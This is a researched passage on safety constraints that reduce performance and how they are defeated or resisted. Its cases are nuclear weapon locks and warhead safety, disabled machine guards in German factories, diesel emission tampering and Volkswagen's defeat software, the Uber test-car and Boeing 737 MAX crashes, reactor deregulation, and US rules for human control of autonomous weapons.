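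Sandia kept PALs physically separate from the devices that prevent accidents because the two have to operate at different times. To prevent an accident, a firing circuit should stay open until the weapon is irrevocably on its way to the target, but a crew that must be ready for war wants the PAL unlocked as soon as a valid order arrives. Safety and readiness conflicted in the first bomb with modern electrical safety devices. The ageing F-4 aircraft that carried it for NATO could not operate one of the devices in flight, and the Air Force chose to keep the bombs on peacetime alert without using that device. Stevens objected and proposed another procedure.

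### The Minuteman code

Minuteman missiles, which are based in underground silos in the American interior, entered service in 1962, and the force grew to 1,000 by the late 1960s. The President and the Bomb lists a paper from August 1963 titled "Permissive Link for Minuteman," so officials were considering a lock for the missiles by then. The Minuteman lock acted on the missile's launch system instead of the warhead, but it served the same purpose as a warhead lock.

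In January 2004, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, asked Robert McNamara, defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, about these locks. Blair (2004) writes in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that McNamara replied confidently that he had personally seen to their installation. According to Blair, Strategic Air Command (SAC) had set the code to eight zeros and left it there. He writes that the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks interfering with a wartime launch order, when a code might not get through.

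Ten years later the House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether this was true. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's answer that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

Blair (2015) replied with the Air Force's own manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 states that the switches on the enabling panel "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist in the same manual has no step for entering a code, which suggests that crews were not expected to change the setting before a launch. In a series of manuals going back to 1962, the first checklist to mention an unlock code dates from March 1978.

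SAC's official history for 1977, written the following year and later declassified, is stronger evidence. It says the command needed to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from the centre. A new panel would enable the missiles only after the crew received a code in the launch order itself. The passage doesn't mention zeros, but it shows that until then the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles. The Air Force could perhaps defend its denial by arguing that a row of zeros isn't really a code, but that would amount to saying that there had been no lock.

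The evidence is thinner for the 1960s. Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, according to the National Park Service, so he could not testify from experience about that decade, and his case for it depends on the absence of unlock codes from the manuals. The zeros left the missiles without a technical barrier, but crews still had to follow the two-man rule, which requires two qualified people to watch each other whenever they are near nuclear weapons or their controls.

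### Why the lock became acceptable in 1977

SAC wanted to save money by cutting the number of Minuteman crews. The remaining crews would have to go on alert more often, so to make this bearable the command decided to let one crew member sleep during a shift. Because a sleeping officer can't watch the other one, the project, called Rivet Save, replaced that check with a working lock. The 1977 history gives the purpose as preventing an unauthorised launch "while one crewmember slept".

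Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force had knowingly allowed it. If so, for years the missiles had neither a working lock nor a second person reliably keeping watch.

The lock, which SAC had seen as a handicap, now let it run the same force with fewer people. That gave the command a reason to accept the lock even if it was no more worried about a rogue launch than before. The gain in safety was smaller than it looks, because SAC relaxed a human barrier when it added the technical one. Another obstacle to the lock may have been shrinking at the same time. Feaver and Geers mention a reported plan in 1976 to withdraw some or all of the commanders' advance authority, which would have removed one reason to avoid codes. SAC's explanation doesn't connect that plan to its acceptance of the lock.

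Codes are now an accepted part of the system. Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the missiles today, says they are needed both to enable and to launch a Minuteman III. On the "always" side, US Strategic Command must report each year on the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out, according to Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The command doesn't combine this figure with the reliability of the weapons, so the overall chance that an order would succeed is unknown.

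### Submarines without locks

The US Navy resisted nuclear weapon locks the longest. In 1990 a panel of physicists reported to Congress that the Air Force's missiles and bombs had satisfactory controls, including permissive action links (PALs). Crews on the Navy's Trident submarines needed outside authorization to launch, but they were physically able to launch without any outside information. The panel's report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), praises the Navy's care and recommends evaluating whether this exception should continue.

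Defenders of the exception usually argued that a submerged submarine may be hard to reach by radio, especially after an attack on the transmitters, so a lock could disarm the part of the force most likely to survive. They also argued that theft or a rogue officer is less of a worry on a submarine, because outsiders can't easily enter it and a launch requires many people to cooperate. This second argument is weaker against a captain who persuades the crew that a false order is real.

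Britain relied more openly on trust. BBC *Newsnight* reported in 2007, from papers in the National Archives, that the government's chief scientific adviser had proposed PALs for British weapons in 1966. The Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. Unlike SAC's concern that a code might not arrive, this objection was about the honour of the service, so better radios could not answer it.

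According to Mello's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1995), the United States planned by 1995 to add PALs to its submarine missiles. Kennedy had ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe 33 years earlier.

### Strong links and weak links

The 1990 panel dealt mainly with devices that protect nuclear weapons from fires, crashes and lightning, rather than with locks, which guard against unauthorized use. Congress set up the panel after the weapons laboratories publicly raised doubts about several weapons. Sidney Drell chaired it, and the other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes.

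Modern electrical protection starts by sealing the parts that detonate the warhead inside a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can enter only through two switches, called strong links. One closes after the operator supplies a specific signal, and the other only after it senses motion that matches the weapon's intended flight. Tests suggest that a single strong link fails to isolate the warhead in fewer than one in 1,000 accidents. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is

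0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001

or one in a million, which is the 1968 standard.

A severe fire could damage both switches at once, and then they would not fail independently. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the warhead needs to detonate. It breaks permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links can withstand, so a fire should disable the weapon before the strong links fail.

Sandia developed this system in 1972, and it entered the stockpile in 1977. By the beginning of 1990, 52% of American nuclear weapons had it. The panel described it as relatively simple and inexpensive, so loss of military performance does little to explain why the rest lacked it. Money and priorities explain more, since the programme for improving old weapons had long had a lower priority than building new ones.

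### SRAM-A and fifteen years of warnings

SAC's bombers carried SRAM-A, a short-range missile whose warhead lacked the modern electrical system. Loaded bombers stood near runways, ready for take-off. The panel was concerned that a fire during an engine-start drill, or a crash by another aircraft, could scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion.

The resistance began inside the laboratory. Stevens describes a 1974 meeting at which two Sandia vice-presidents opposed a plan to refit older bombs with better protection. They argued that refitting the bombs would suggest Sandia had done imperfect work, that newer weapons would soon replace them, and that the money would do more good in research. The plan's supporters went ahead, and in November 1974 vice-president Glenn Fowler wrote to the government's head of military applications, recommending that it retire, refit or replace eleven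 types of aircraft-delivered weapon by 1985. Until then, he recommended restricting alert duty to missions that national security absolutely required.

Stevens describes the response as mostly delay in the form of detailed studies. To make the danger vivid, Sandia staff showed visitors weapon parts that had been through fires and crushing, and by 1990 about 5,000 people had seen the briefing. In 1985, a presidential task group called it "distressing" that modification of the weapons had begun only in 1984, although the technical means had existed since 1973.

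The Defense Department acted quickly once the problem became public. In May 1990 the directors of the weapons laboratories told Congress of their concern, and the *Washington Post* reported that the department had decided to keep the missile on alert. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off the alert bombers on 8 June, about two weeks later and before a joint safety study had finished. The study concluded in July that the missile's safety was inadequate.

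Publicity is the obvious explanation, but the end of the Cold War could also explain the timing, and one case isn't enough to separate the two causes. As the Cold War ended, a bomber on the runway with a loaded missile was less valuable to the Air Force than it had been in 1974. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues also predicts that a side will choose more safety when it has less to fear from its rival.

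The withdrawal was also incomplete, because the Air Force could still keep the missiles in reserve for a war. The restriction would therefore lapse in a crisis, when an accident was most likely. The panel warned that crews would then be loading the missiles under great stress.

### Safer explosive for the W88

Every nuclear warhead contains chemical explosive, which compresses the plutonium to start the nuclear reaction. An accident that detonates this explosive can spread plutonium dust without causing a nuclear explosion. The panel estimated that such a detonation in a typical warhead could contaminate about 100 square kilometres downwind, compared with about one square kilometre if the explosive only burned.

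Insensitive high explosive makes this much less likely. *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, an extract from the panel's report (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), states that conventional high explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles per hour, while the insensitive type detonates only at 1,200 to 1,300. But the insensitive type has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a designer needs about 50% more of it by weight, and more space, to get the same energy.

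In 1978 a Senate committee strongly recommended insensitive high explosive for all future nuclear weapons, and it entered the stockpile in 1979. A 1983 understanding between the Defense and Energy departments required it in new weapons unless operational requirements called for the smaller, more energetic conventional kind. This exception had a clear physical basis for nuclear artillery shells, which had to fit a gun barrel 155 millimetres or 8 inches wide. By 1990 only 25% of the stockpile had insensitive high explosive.

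The W88 warhead for the Navy's Trident II submarine missile was a closer call, because designers could have used either explosive. Each missile was to carry eight W88s. The panel set out what the safer explosive would have cost the Navy, and what a safer propellant in the rocket's third stage would have cost:

| Safer choice | What the Navy would keep | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Insensitive explosive | Range and eight warheads | A modest part of each warhead's yield |
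| Insensitive explosive | Yield and eight warheads | Perhaps 10% of maximum range |
| Insensitive explosive | Yield and range | One of the eight warheads |
| Propellant that does not detonate | Yield and eight warheads | 100 to 150 nautical miles, less than 4% of maximum range |

The first three rows are alternatives, so the Navy would have had to accept only one of them. If a submarine could patrol anywhere within range of its target, a 10% loss of range would shrink its patrol area by 19%, leaving an enemy less ocean to search.

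The propellant matters because the W88 warheads sit in a ring around the third-stage motor. If the motor exploded during loading, it could drive fragments into several warheads at once. The Navy loaded its missiles with the warheads already attached, and the panel pointed out that attaching them after the missile was in its launch tube would remove this danger. This change in procedure would not have reduced range or yield.

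### Was the Navy right?

When the government chose the conventional explosive in 1983, it said that range with a full load was militarily important and that the safer explosive would bring almost no benefit, because submarine missiles are kept in isolated places, away from airfields and aircraft crashes.

The accident record gave this some support. In *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, a 1990 reply to Congress, the Livermore physicist Kidder identified two accidents in which a warhead's chemical explosive detonated, at Palomares, Spain, in 1966 and at Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Both involved B-52 bombers. Kidder knew of no submarine-missile accident that had scattered plutonium. He thought insensitive explosive would clearly make the W88 safer, but that the warhead met the requirements without it. He argued that the Navy, in return for the exemption, had a duty to be more careful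 in handling and loading.

The Navy went further, with Rear Admiral John Mitchell telling a Senate committee in 1993 that there would be "no gain in safety" from the change. His claim is hard to reconcile with the impact figures unless he meant that an accident severe enough to matter would never happen. John Deutch of the Defense Department argued more defensibly that month that the change was not worth its cost of more than $3 billion.

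Deutch's argument can be roughly checked against the panel's estimate that cleaning up after one warhead would cost half a billion dollars or more. At half a billion dollars per accident, replacing the explosive would have to prevent six accidents to recover its cost in clean-up savings alone, and no such accident had happened with submarine missiles. But an accident during loading could involve several warheads at a naval base, and the calculation leaves out deaths and the small chance of a nuclear explosion. It also uses the price of changing a warhead after production had begun. In 1983, before any W88s existed, choosing the safer explosive would mainly have meant less range, lower yield or one fewer warhead.

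By 1990 the loss of performance from safer materials, which had looked serious during the arms race, was also becoming small. The panel expected arms treaties to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. With a lighter load, a Trident II with the safer explosive and propellant could have flown farther than the version then in service.

The panel asked for a prompt review of whether to continue with the W88 or use a pause in production to change it. A review by the Navy, the Air Force and the Defense and Energy departments then found too little evidence to justify changing the warheads or propellants on any ballistic missile, according to 1992 testimony that Mello quotes.

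Mello also reports that by 1995 Drell no longer thought it worthwhile to redesign the nuclear parts of warheads for greater safety, given the harm to reliability, arms control and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Mello himself concludes that retirements and new handling procedures had mostly resolved the panel's concerns. Older weapons without modern electrical protection were leaving the stockpile, and the United States had taken its nuclear bombers off alert in 1991. Mello wrote the paper for a campaign group that opposed new spending on the weapons laboratories.

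The laboratories had interests as well. von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* describes how warhead safety became their leading argument against a nuclear test ban in 1990, after earlier arguments about Soviet cheating and the reliability of old warheads. Safer designs meant more tests and more work for the designers. In the W88 dispute, the Navy would lose performance and the laboratories would gain a mission if the safety case succeeded, so neither was neutral about how much safety was enough.

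The rules gave designers little reason to exceed the minimum level of safety. Stevens lists "No Premium for Safer" among Sandia's guiding principles. Once competing designs had met the safety threshold, the choice between them was supposed to depend on cost, size, weight and other qualities. This kept designers from trading away required safety, but any further safety that added weight put a design at a disadvantage.

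### What declassified records can establish

Declassified papers are good evidence of what a rule required and when it changed. The Minuteman manuals are especially useful because the Air Force wrote them to instruct crews, not to persuade Congress forty years later. SAC's history adds that the command wanted crews to sleep on duty, a motive it had little reason to invent because it was unflattering.

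The same papers contain much less information on how often people broke the rules. Blair cites a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents with Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, released under the Freedom of Information Act. The incidents range from faulty equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules. Nobody can calculate a rate of disobedience from that number without knowing how many incidents went unreported, and a unit that reported its incidents more honestly would look worse on such a list.

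Secrecy also hides details that would settle some arguments. The 1990 panel assessed individual weapons in a classified section, so outsiders can see how much range the W88 would have lost but not the full estimate of its danger. Stevens also wrote a classified version of his history, which he says includes the outcomes of some contentious events that the public version omits. The public version itself needs careful reading because Stevens took part in many of the disputes on Sandia's side.

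Which documents become public depends partly on who requests them. The National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, says that almost all of a sample of documents behind Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents were released through its own specific requests or through research at the US National Archives. Researchers tend to ask about accidents and scandals, so a lock that worked for thirty years may appear in few public records. Published information can also become secret again. *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?* (Burr 2006) describes missile numbers that the Pentagon published in 1971, later treated as secret, and released again in 2006 after an appeal.

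Outside checks could not fill these gaps at the time. Arms-treaty inspectors count missiles and warheads, and a missile with its code set to zeros looks the same as one with a working lock. A Soviet government that wanted to match American restraint could not have told whether the Americans were exercising any. McNamara, who ran the Pentagon for seven years, apparently could not tell whether they were either.

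## Defeated safety devices on machines and vehicles: surveys and accident investigations

Defeated safety devices are easier for inspectors to detect in factories than they were at Strategic Air Command, where hardly anyone from outside could see whether the missile locks worked. A taped switch is visible to anyone who looks in the right place. Yet Germany had no reliable figures on defeated machine guards until 2006, partly because its accident statistics had no code for them.

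### Machine guards in German factories

German firms insure their workers against accidents through industry-specific insurers, which also inspect workplaces. In 2004 the metalworking insurers and their research institutes ran two surveys. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) report in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* that 940 people answered the first, a short questionnaire. About 65% were inspectors or safety specialists, and the rest were other factory staff and managers on training courses. The respondents estimated that just under 37% of the protective devices on machines were out of action, permanently or for particular jobs. The safety specialists employed by firms put the share at just under a third.

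The 37% figure is based on pooled opinion, not a count of devices. The researchers judged that a full count across roughly 133,000 metalworking firms would have paralysed the inspectorates for years. Repetition has nonetheless made the figure seem more certain, and the insurers' own later survey cites it as proof that people had defeated more than a third of all devices.

The respondents may also have misjudged how many accidents defeated devices cause. They blamed them for just under a quarter of all workplace accidents. The insurers recorded about 677,000 machine accidents from 1996 to 2000, and a quarter of those alone would be more than 30,000 a year. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) puts injuries from defeated devices at about 10,000 a year, but the published results of the newer survey it cites contain no such count. Safety may have improved in the two decades between the estimates, but the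 threefold gap is a reason to treat both as rough guesses.

For the second survey, inspectors on routine visits filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a defeated device or an employee pointed one out, documenting 202 machines. The sample can't show how common the practice is, because every machine in it had a defeated device, but it is much better evidence of how and why people defeat guards. It probably includes too many taped switches and too few software tricks.

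Most of the machines were not old, as 58% dated from 1995 or later. Defeating a device took about 12 minutes on average, and about three quarters of cases required no special tool or key. Operators could quickly undo 90% of the changes, so inspectors who announce their visits may miss them.

Saving time was the most common motive. In the short questionnaire, 43% of the reasons that people volunteered concerned faster work, time pressure or higher output. When the inspectors asked operators what they gained, about a quarter named speed or productivity, and a similar share said that they could now see what the tool was doing. Some operators had little choice, because about 30% to 40% of the machines whose guards they had defeated for set-up or automatic running had no safe way to do the job. Neither questionnaire asked about competitors, so the link between defeated safety devices and price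 competition is an inference.

In 69% of the cases where an operator had bypassed a guard for a special task, it was still bypassed when normal production resumed. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on average and inspectors at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since operators who work many shifts without an accident come to expect none. They consider the inspectors' rating roughly correct, although inspectors are biased too, because they see the injuries. Accidents had occurred on about 27 of the machines, but the defeated device did not cause all of them.

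Managers more often tolerated the defeating of guards than encouraged it. In the second survey, nearly 60% of respondents said that their firm tolerated the practice, and the share was higher in firms with fewer than 250 employees (86%) than in larger ones (56%). About 14% said that their firm expected operators to defeat guards. After allowing for pressure from coworkers, Apfeld and colleagues concluded that management actively wanted it in about 7% of cases. In ten cases, the machine's manufacturer had supplied the means, such as a key or a code.

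The insurers' research institute repeated the survey online between 2020 and 2022. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (2024) reports the answers of 839 people, most of them safety specialists. They estimated that 27.2% of machines had a defeated device, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 37%, because the earlier question was about devices in metalworking and the new one was about machines in every industry. For wood and metal firms alone, the new estimate was 29.6%. 57% of respondents thought the practice had become rarer over ten years, while 19% thought it had become more common. The institute recruited respondents through trade fairs, magazines and social media, so people who cared about the problem were probably more likely to answer.

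Half the respondents knew of a case in which a superior had been aware of a defeated device. At firms where superiors had tolerated at least one case, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% at other firms, and 37% had had a resulting accident, compared with 18%. DGUV attributes these differences to managers' behaviour. Causation could also run the other way, since a manager in a factory with many defeated guards has more chances to notice one. The same person also answered both questions, so a disillusioned safety officer might give negative answers to each.

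### Designing away the motive

EN 1088, the older European standard for interlocks, called for designs that were difficult to defeat. Its successor, the international standard ISO 14119, also calls for designers to reduce the motive for defeating them. The designer reviews the tasks a machine requires, such as setting up or clearing a jam, and judges whether each would be quicker or easier with the guard disabled. If so, the designer first tries to remove that advantage, for instance by adding a mode that lets the machine run with the guard open, provided the tool moves slowly and the operator holds down a switch. If a motive remains, the standard calls for extra obstacles, such as hidden switches or parts coded so that a spare from the storeroom won't work in their place.

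Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, likewise blames most defeated guards on machines whose protection makes set-up, troubleshooting or cleaning difficult or impossible. The newer German survey fits this view, with 63% of respondents naming troubleshooting and 52% naming set-up as times when people most often defeat devices. About 45% said that people often or constantly defeated movable guards, such as doors, but only 15% said so of devices like light barriers, which stay out of the way until somebody reaches into the danger zone. But a light barrier is also harder to bypass with a piece of wire, so the comparison doesn't show whether people defeat such devices less often because they have less reason to or because it is more difficult.

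A light barrier also cannot stop a flying piece of metal, so some machines need a solid guard even if operators dislike it. Better protection can also cost more than a buyer will pay. In the newer survey, 65% of respondents from large firms said their firm considered the risk of safety devices being defeated when buying a machine, compared with 34% of those from firms with fewer than 50 employees. A standard that governs the design of new machines will reach these small firms last, and nobody has yet measured how much effect it has had.

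### Diesel pickups without emission controls

Removing a truck's emission controls harms people downwind, whereas defeating a machine guard mainly endangers the operator. *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020), by enforcement staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), estimates that more than 550,000 trucks had lost their emission controls, about 15% of the diesel trucks built with them. The count covers pickups of 8,500 to 14,000 pounds altered after 2009 and before 2020, according to DieselNet (2020). Because EPA could not inspect every truck in the country, its staff worked from the supply side, combining evidence from about five years of civil investigations into tampering.

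Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* reports that the altered trucks are expected to emit an extra 570,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 5,000 tons of particulates over their lifetimes, equivalent to putting 9 million more legal diesel pickups on the road. That is about a ton of nitrogen oxides per altered truck, and each one pollutes as much as about sixteen legal trucks.

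EPA explains that the estimate depends on known sales of the parts and software. Some buyers may never have installed what they bought, which would make the number too high. But the estimate also omits sales by sellers whom nobody investigated, and that error is probably larger. CleanTechnica's *Diesel Cheating May Involve Millions Of Pickup Trucks* (2020) quotes the agency's warning that the full extent of tampering is "difficult to estimate" and its belief that tampering occurs in most or all categories of vehicle. Sales records don't show why owners wanted the controls removed, but they do show that sellers had built a business on defeating a legal requirement.

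In the five years to 2020, EPA resolved more than 50 cases. A judge ordered Freedom Performance, a web retailer, to pay $7.058 million for 13,928 violations, or about $510 each, and another seller, Spartan Diesel, to pay $4.1 million for 5,000, or $820 each. Even with a 50% chance of such a penalty, a seller would expect to lose only about $250 to $410 per device, which a good profit margin could cover.

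The agency made these devices a national enforcement priority, but in January 2026 the US Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems. That left civil penalties as the main federal sanction. State inspectors can also catch missing hardware, if they are willing to fail the truck.

### When the manufacturer does the defeating

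Volkswagen built software into its cars that detected official emissions tests and ran the emissions controls fully only during them. On the road, the software cut the controls back, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit. SEJ's *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution* puts the number of cars in the millions worldwide, including about half a million in the United States.

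In the statement of facts attached to its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen accepted that supervisors had realised they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American emissions limit and attract enough American buyers. The company chose to pretend to meet the limit. Regulators missed this for years because the cars' software detected the conditions under which they ran their tests. The deception came to light after university researchers measured emissions on the road.

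FindLaw reports $14.7 billion in settlements and a $2.8 billion criminal fine, and notes that the authorities had an easier task with a single offender than they have with hundreds of tuning shops. The settlements equal about $29,000 per affected car in the United States, though much of that money went to buying back cars and compensating owners.

The engine maker Cummins later faced a similar case over pickups in the class EPA had studied. In 2024 it agreed to a settlement worth more than $2 billion, according to AI Analytics' *Cummins*, a copy of EPA's case record. Cummins admitted no wrongdoing but must recall hundreds of thousands of RAM trucks and replace their engine software.

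### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving computer hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which was active when a person drove but was switched off whenever Uber's computer was in control.

Both companies gave an engineering reason, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

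Uber's computer had a much weaker form of emergency braking. On detecting an emergency, it held back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the human operator to act. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, the computer slowed it only gently and sounded an alert. The investigators' timeline can be set beside a simulation in which Volvo estimated what its own system would have done:

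| Seconds before impact | Uber's computer and operator | Volvo's system, as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Computer first detects the woman, as a vehicle | |
| 2.5 | Computer takes her for a cyclist in the next lane | Warns the driver |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Computer recognises an emergency and starts the one-second delay | |
| 0.2 | Delay ends, alert sounds | |
| 0.02 | Operator starts to steer | |

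The car struck her at 39 miles per hour. Volvo simulated 20 variations in her movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the margin is large.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. Needless hard braking would presumably have caused more. But the conflict between the two systems could be resolved, since after the crash Uber made Volvo's braking available while the computer was driving. The NTSB objected specifically that Uber had switched off Volvo's system without replacing its "full capabilities".

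The board primarily blamed the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone, and then Uber's inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no dedicated safety manager, rarely checked on its operators, and had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Uber had rivals in driverless cars, but the board did not mention competition in its findings, so they don't support treating the case as the result of a race. A wish to save money or time may still explain some of Uber's choices.

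### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Investigators of the Boeing 737 MAX blamed competition. Two of the airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused a flight-control function called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, examined how the aircraft had won approval.

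Boeing was trying to catch up with the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's competing airliner. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reproduces the committee's finding that Boeing faced "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with it. This pressure led to wide-ranging efforts to cut costs and stay on schedule. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* quotes Representative Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, on the countdown clocks that senior managers installed in conference rooms. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, offered little resistance. Its managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to the committee's report, quoted in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

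Boeing wanted to avoid pilot training more than any other constraint. Airlines already employed thousands of 737 pilots, and a new model would be cheaper to introduce if those pilots needed only a short computer course instead of simulator sessions. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. MCAS was commercially awkward because a conspicuous new function might have led regulators to require that training. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as new could mean more certification work and more training. The manual that pilots received before the first crash did not explain MCAS.

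This evidence is unusually direct because it includes a contract and internal records from before the crashes. The evidence that rivalry caused the crashes is weaker. Airbus was competing with Boeing for the same customers, and its A320neo had no comparable crashes, so competition can't be the whole explanation. Investigators examine aircraft programmes only after something has gone wrong, so nobody knows how many programmes without accidents also had countdown clocks.

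### Reactors that lose money when they stop

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) avoids that problem by comparing many American nuclear plants, most of which never had a serious accident. From the late 1990s, electricity reforms led price-regulated utilities to sell about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent companies, which earned whatever the wholesale market paid. Critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. To test this, the study compared the change in safety at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at those the utilities kept. For example, if yearly incidents had fallen from 2.0 to 1.2 at the sold reactors and from 2.0 to 1.5 at the others, 0.5 of the fall at the sold reactors would reflect a national trend, and the remaining 0.3 would be the estimated effect of the sale.

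With the real data, the sold reactors did somewhat better than the comparison would predict. Hausman reports that they had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. The individual estimates are noisy because such events are rare. But the sold reactors were also generating more, by about 10 percentage points according to Davis and Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, and more running time would normally bring more incidents.

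Hausman's explanation is that a stopped reactor earns nothing. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes $20 above its running costs per megawatt-hour (an invented but plausible margin), a one-day outage costs its owner 1,000 × 24 × $20 = $480,000, plus repairs. A utility whose regulated prices cover its costs loses less. An owner in a competitive market therefore has a strong reason to maintain the plant well enough to avoid malfunctions and shutdown orders.

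The German machine operators also wanted to avoid stoppages, but this led them to defeat their guards. Opening an interlocked door stops a lathe every time, whereas an accident rarely does. At a reactor, by contrast, poor safety is itself a common cause of lost output. In Tsoy's model, competition raises safety spending under much the same condition, when a firm's own errors quickly cost it money.

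Later work weakens the claim that competition made the reactors safer. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as faults in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Neither study detected a loss of safety, which contradicts the critics' prediction of a clear deterioration, although a modest decline could escape notice because such events are so rare.

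Incident counts can also mislead because plant staff write many of the reports. Bizet (2017) found that local monitoring of French nuclear plants made managers comply better with reporting rules but did not make them take more care. Judged only by the number of reports, the monitored plants would have seemed more dangerous. The American plants could seem safer than they were if their new owners reported less. An emergency shutdown is hard to conceal because the plant stops supplying the grid, but a small fire is easier to leave out.

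Hausman's data include no reactor catastrophes. Hausman assumes that the risk of one rises and falls with the rate of everyday incidents, which nobody can check directly. The law also limits what an owner would have to pay after a catastrophe, so market incentives alone would leave that risk too high. Hausman's explanation depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant and an owner with years of profit ahead. When a plant is about to shut permanently, a long outage costs its owner little, and some repairs may no longer seem worth making.

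## Human control of autonomous weapons: military policy, battlefield reports and treaty talks

Requiring a person to approve each attack is a safety constraint that reduces performance mainly by adding delay. An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets after activation without further human action, avoids that delay. Supporters of such weapons argue that radio links fail, that some attacks come too fast for people to respond, that trained operators are scarce, and that rivals will automate anyway. Each argument has some truth, but they apply to different steps in an attack, and a reason to automate one step is often a weak reason to automate the next.

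### Who does what in an attack

| Step | What a person does | What software can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Watches video, radar or intercepted signals for something worth attacking | Scans the same feeds and marks likely targets |
| Identify | Decides whether the object is a tank, a tractor or an ambulance | Compares it with stored examples and gives a match score |
| Approve | Weighs orders, law and bystanders, then orders the strike | Fires once the match score passes a set level |
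| Stop | Calls off the attack if a civilian appears or the target surrenders | Aborts only on conditions that a programmer foresaw |

American policy classifies weapons by the role of the human operator. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a human "in the loop" picks the target, and the weapon may then carry out the attack on its own, as a guided missile does when it steers itself after launch. With a supervised autonomous weapon, a human "on the loop" watches the weapon choose targets and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets without any human involvement after activation.

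These categories depend on who selects the target, which has become harder to determine. An officer who approves fifty targets from a list has formally selected them, but software determined what went on the list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, even if a conventional missile does the damage. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

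### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023, sets the US military's rules for autonomous weapons. It does not ban them. As the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon.

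A commander can exercise human judgment in this sense without operating the weapon directly. He or she might establish that a stretch of sea contains only enemy warships, then release a weapon that chooses among them. The judgment lies in deciding where, when and why to use it. The American wording is no vaguer than that of its allies. Britain's forces work to a standard of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

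The directive is more exact about testing. A weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from the operator. The system must be tested again after any change to how it operates, including changes caused by machine learning.

Covered weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces can field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first decision and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

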